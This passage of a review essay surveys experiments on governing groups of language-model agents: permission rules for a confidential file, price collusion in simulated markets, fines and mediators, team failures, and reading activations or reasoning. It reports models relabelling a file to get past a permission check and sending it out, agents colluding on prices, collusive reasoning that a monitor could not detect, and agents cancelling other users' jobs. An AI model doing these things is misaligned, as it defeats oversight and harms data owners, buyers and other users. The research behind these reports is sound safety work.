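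A rule also has to check the right part of the state. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave a model a confidential file and a choice of specialists to work on it. The specialist at another organisation often paid more than the one inside, but the file could go there only after approval or an authorised removal of sensitive content. Each form of governance had 384 runs:

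| Governance | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Brief rule in the prompt | 27 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt, with the file's original permission | 7 |
| Program that checks the file's current permission | 22 |
| Program that checks the file's original permission | 0 |

Some models changed the file to get past the program that checked its current permission. In one run, the model relabelled the file, which changed its permission to "allowed", and then sent it out. All 22 violations under that program happened in scenarios that made this possible, and DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them. Agents in the smart home cannot do this, because they cannot edit what the governor sees. The program that checked the original permission blocked attempts in 51 runs, and in 44 of these the model then finished the job legitimately.

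Messages are harder to govern because the same words can be harmless or collusive. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), an "overseer" model scored sellers' messages for collusion from 1 to 4. The punishment permanently limited all sellers to five characters per message. A price such as 98.50 fits within that limit, so the sellers could still have told each other what to charge.

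### High prices without an agreement

Language models can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's past prices and were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level, and sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, according to Garra's (2026) summary in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*.

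Agents set higher prices when the prompt included a warning against undermining profitability than when it included a statement that lower prices sell more. Fish and colleagues also restarted some runs from earlier points, after replacing an agent's notes with worries about a price war. The agent then set higher prices, which suggests that fear of retaliation contributed to the high prices.

### A public rulebook for a market

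*Institutional AI* tests whether a governor can stop this kind of behaviour in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce, as in the earlier example of a cap on output. Two firms can each make the same two products. The first product costs one firm 40 per unit and the other firm 50, and these costs are reversed for the second product. The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each making only the product it can make more cheaply.

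The governor follows a "governance graph", a public file that lists the possible statuses of a firm, the permitted moves between them and the consequences of each. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended, with routes back for good behaviour. An ordinary program looks for four signs of collusion:

- Both firms change their output in the same direction at once.
- Their outputs stay nearly equal for several rounds.
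- One firm dominates a product.
- A firm concentrates on one product.

Fines take 35, 75 or 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200. A firm can still produce what it likes unless it is suspended, so the rules against dividing the market are norms backed by sanctions.

The experiment compared this regime with no governance and with a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts. Each regime had 90 runs, divided equally among six combinations of three models. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far the firms had divided the market compared with the competitive equilibrium:

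| | No governance | Ban in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion (4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The graph lowered the average score for all six combinations. The ban in the prompt lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

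The governor intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. The fines could outweigh the gain from dividing the market. By the model's formulas, a perfect division raises each firm's profit from about 1,444 to 1,800 per round, a gain of 356. The lowest fine takes 630 of that 1,800, so dividing the market stops paying if the fine applies in more than about 56 percent of rounds. For the highest fine, the threshold is 20 percent.

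However, the score measures how the firms divide production, which is a poor guide to whether buyers are worse off. In the earlier study that *Institutional AI* replicates, each firm often settled on making about 80 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 5 of the other. This division is scored as severe collusion. But total output of each product is then 85, compared with about 73 in the competitive equilibrium, so buyers pay 57.50 per unit instead of 63.33. Each firm earns about 1,438 per round, slightly less than it would by competing.

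The profits raise the same doubt. Without governance, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, about what competing firms would earn in 28 rounds. The prompts showed agents up to 30 rounds of history, so the runs probably lasted at least that long. If they did, the ungoverned firms earned no more than competing firms would have. The experiment shows the governor can stop firms from specialising, but is weak evidence that this protects buyers.

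The comparison with the ban in the prompt is also flawed because the governed firms received more than fines. Each round, they got a notice with their current status and advice to diversify across products, while the other firms had only a fixed text. Testing the notices without fines would show how much of the improvement came from the advice. The governor also policed two of the measures that made up the score, so some improvement was likely if the firms responded at all.

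### Other experiments with fines and refusals

Garra deducted a penalty from agents' profits without telling them. The penalty grew with the size and duration of overcharging. With the prompt that produced the highest prices, it lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.51, close to the competitive price of 1.47. A warning in the prompt lowered it only to 1.58. Adding a third seller that chose random prices near the competitive level lowered the average price most, to 1.33, though this partly reflects ordinary competition from an extra product. Each average comes from only seven runs.

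Fines worked much less well in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where a "Warden", another copy of the small model that set the prices, decided the fines. Firms gained 44 percent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion without the Warden and 39 percent with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Telling the agents not to collude raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90 and lowered profits, leaving both buyers and firms worse off. A larger model, GPT-5.4, followed such instructions better.

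These results seem to conflict with Abdullah X's, where a detailed prompt prevented every violation. The instructions may explain the difference. In Abdullah X's test, a model could ask for approval to use the outside specialist and receive a payoff of 9 instead of 10, and it was clear which action broke the rule. In a market, no single price is collusive, and an agent that avoids collusion may have to give up a large part of the profit its owner told it to maximise.

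*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) adapted the governance graph to a barter market with 18 language-model agents. The governor watched production and trades, and issued warnings, fines and suspensions to agents that produced too little, traded too rarely or took goods without delivering their own. From round 51, programs that always cheated joined the market. Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned an average of 1,288 with the governor and 1,209 without it. The governor made no difference in the first 50 rounds, before the cheating programs joined.

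A mediator worked better, raising the total to 1,556. The mediator was a neutral program that carried out a trade when both sides chose to use it, so neither could cheat. Language-model saboteurs later reduced this total by 13 percent, mainly by spreading suspicion and making offers that wasted honest agents' time. These results suggest that making cheating impossible works better than punishing it, particularly when the cheaters are programs that don't respond to fines. But Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the ranking could change with more runs.

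The governors in these experiments relied on different amounts of information:

| Experiment | What the governor used | What the researchers also knew | How agents could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Institutional AI* | Output and market shares, plus profits to calculate fines | Costs and demand, which they used to set thresholds | By changing output after reading their status |
| Garra | Prices, compared with the competitive and monopoly prices | Costs and demand, which they used to calculate those two prices | By changing prices as profits fell |
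| Ng and Shen | Production, trades and broken deals | What each good was worth to each agent | By changing how they traded after a warning, though the cheats could not |
| Abdullah X | Proposed actions and file permissions | The payoff from each specialist | By trying something else after a refusal |

Only the governors in the last two rows could have worked without knowing what agents gained. Garra's needed to know costs and demand to calculate the competitive price. Without them, it would have to estimate that price, and if the estimate were too low, it would fine firms that were competing honestly.

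None of the models trained against these rules. They could adapt only to what they saw or wrote down during a run, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents that spend months looking for loopholes. Even within a single round, publishing a limit can change behaviour. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents instructed to maximise the group's welfare requested shares of 100 units of computing power, and the governor cut any request above 30 to 30. Among agents that needed less than 30, 16 of 256 asked for exactly 30 when they knew the limit, compared with 2 when they didn't. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced this to zero.

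### Groups that do badly without breaking a rule

A group can also produce a bad result when no single action is obviously wrong. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent acting for all users with a team in which each user had their own agent. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible value from a shared computing budget, while the team achieved 30 percent. In a fully booked clinic, the single agent fitted in 84 percent of urgent patients on time and rebooked the patients they displaced, while the team managed about 70 percent.

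Different rules helped in different settings. In the clinic, the team's success rate rose to 95 percent when every agent had instructions to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The agents probably followed these instructions because doing so also helped their own patients. On the computing budget, it helped to add an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own.

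In group food orders and bookings, failures often happened because an agent checked out before reading another user's request. Written house rules against this helped, but the teams still did much worse than a single agent. Paliskara and colleagues then had the platform block checkout until the agent had read its messages. In reruns of Opus 5 teams that had failed, 73 percent honoured the request with this check and 46 percent without it. The check depended only on whether the agent had unread messages, not on what anyone wanted.

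Banning agents from cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent would protect those users but might lower the total value of the completed work. In the computing budget task, GPT and Qwen agents interfered in this way about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams whose members shared the same goals. A manager and eight programmers, all copies of one model, built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, balancing missed cases against cost. When the model was Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with the team's software than with software built by one agent. On a news recommendation task, the same model had the smallest gap of the five tested, at 3 points, so a model's gap on one task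 was a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed cases and try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

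A governor that can only forbid actions cannot make anyone run a test, but it could block the software's release until the record shows that one was run, much as the ordering platform refused to check out. This would solve only part of the problem, because some teams found that their software was missing cases and did not fix it.

Groups of similar agents can also fail because they all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine and gave each agent a different number. With the model Sol, this raised the average number of completions from 6.00 to 7.25. Giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Similar agents can use different numbers to make different choices, so a governor may be able to spread them out without knowing their preferences. This didn't work with Haiku agents, which all made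 the same choice whatever numbers they received.

Agents can also write their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a simulated fishery proposed rules and voted on them. Making rules this way raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the fishery could not feed everyone.

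### Evidence from inside the model

A governor might do better if it could also look inside the agents. *Collusion Risks* has some of the strongest evidence for this. It recorded the model's internal activations, the numerical signals in its network, at moments that led to more collusion and moments that led to more competition, then used the difference to adjust the activations while the model reasoned about prices. This brought the average price to 1.49, almost the competitive level of 1.47, and worked better than any prompt or fine it tried. Adjusting the activations in the opposite direction gave the firms 78 percent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion.

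The model's written reasoning was much less informative. Another model read it and put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent, no matter how collusive the prices were. A panel of seven models did no better. Written reasoning is still somewhat useful as evidence, because it changed clearly when the prompt told agents to collude. But harmless-looking reasoning doesn't show that an agent is pricing competitively.

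Transcripts can also help a governor choose a remedy. Srinivasan and colleagues used a model to read the agents' transcripts, which showed whether teams had failed to notice the harm, passed responsibility to someone else or explained the harm away. The finished software alone would not have revealed this.

In practice, a platform often has no such evidence. An agent may run on its owner's servers and send the platform only orders. The owner can withhold the agent's reasoning or replace the model overnight. A rule the platform enforces on actions still applies after the model is replaced. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) tests an institution by replacing the model it governs. It contrasts its findings with those of an earlier fishery simulation, where results collapsed with weaker models, and says they differ because the fishery simulation enforced none of the outcomes it measured.

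*Collusion Risks* proposes that AI agents pass behavioural tests in simulated markets before they may set real prices. A platform could require a test certificate without seeing inside the model. But in Fish and colleagues' experiment, changing a few sentences in the prompt moved prices substantially, so a certificate would have to cover both the prompt and the model, and expire when the owner changed either.
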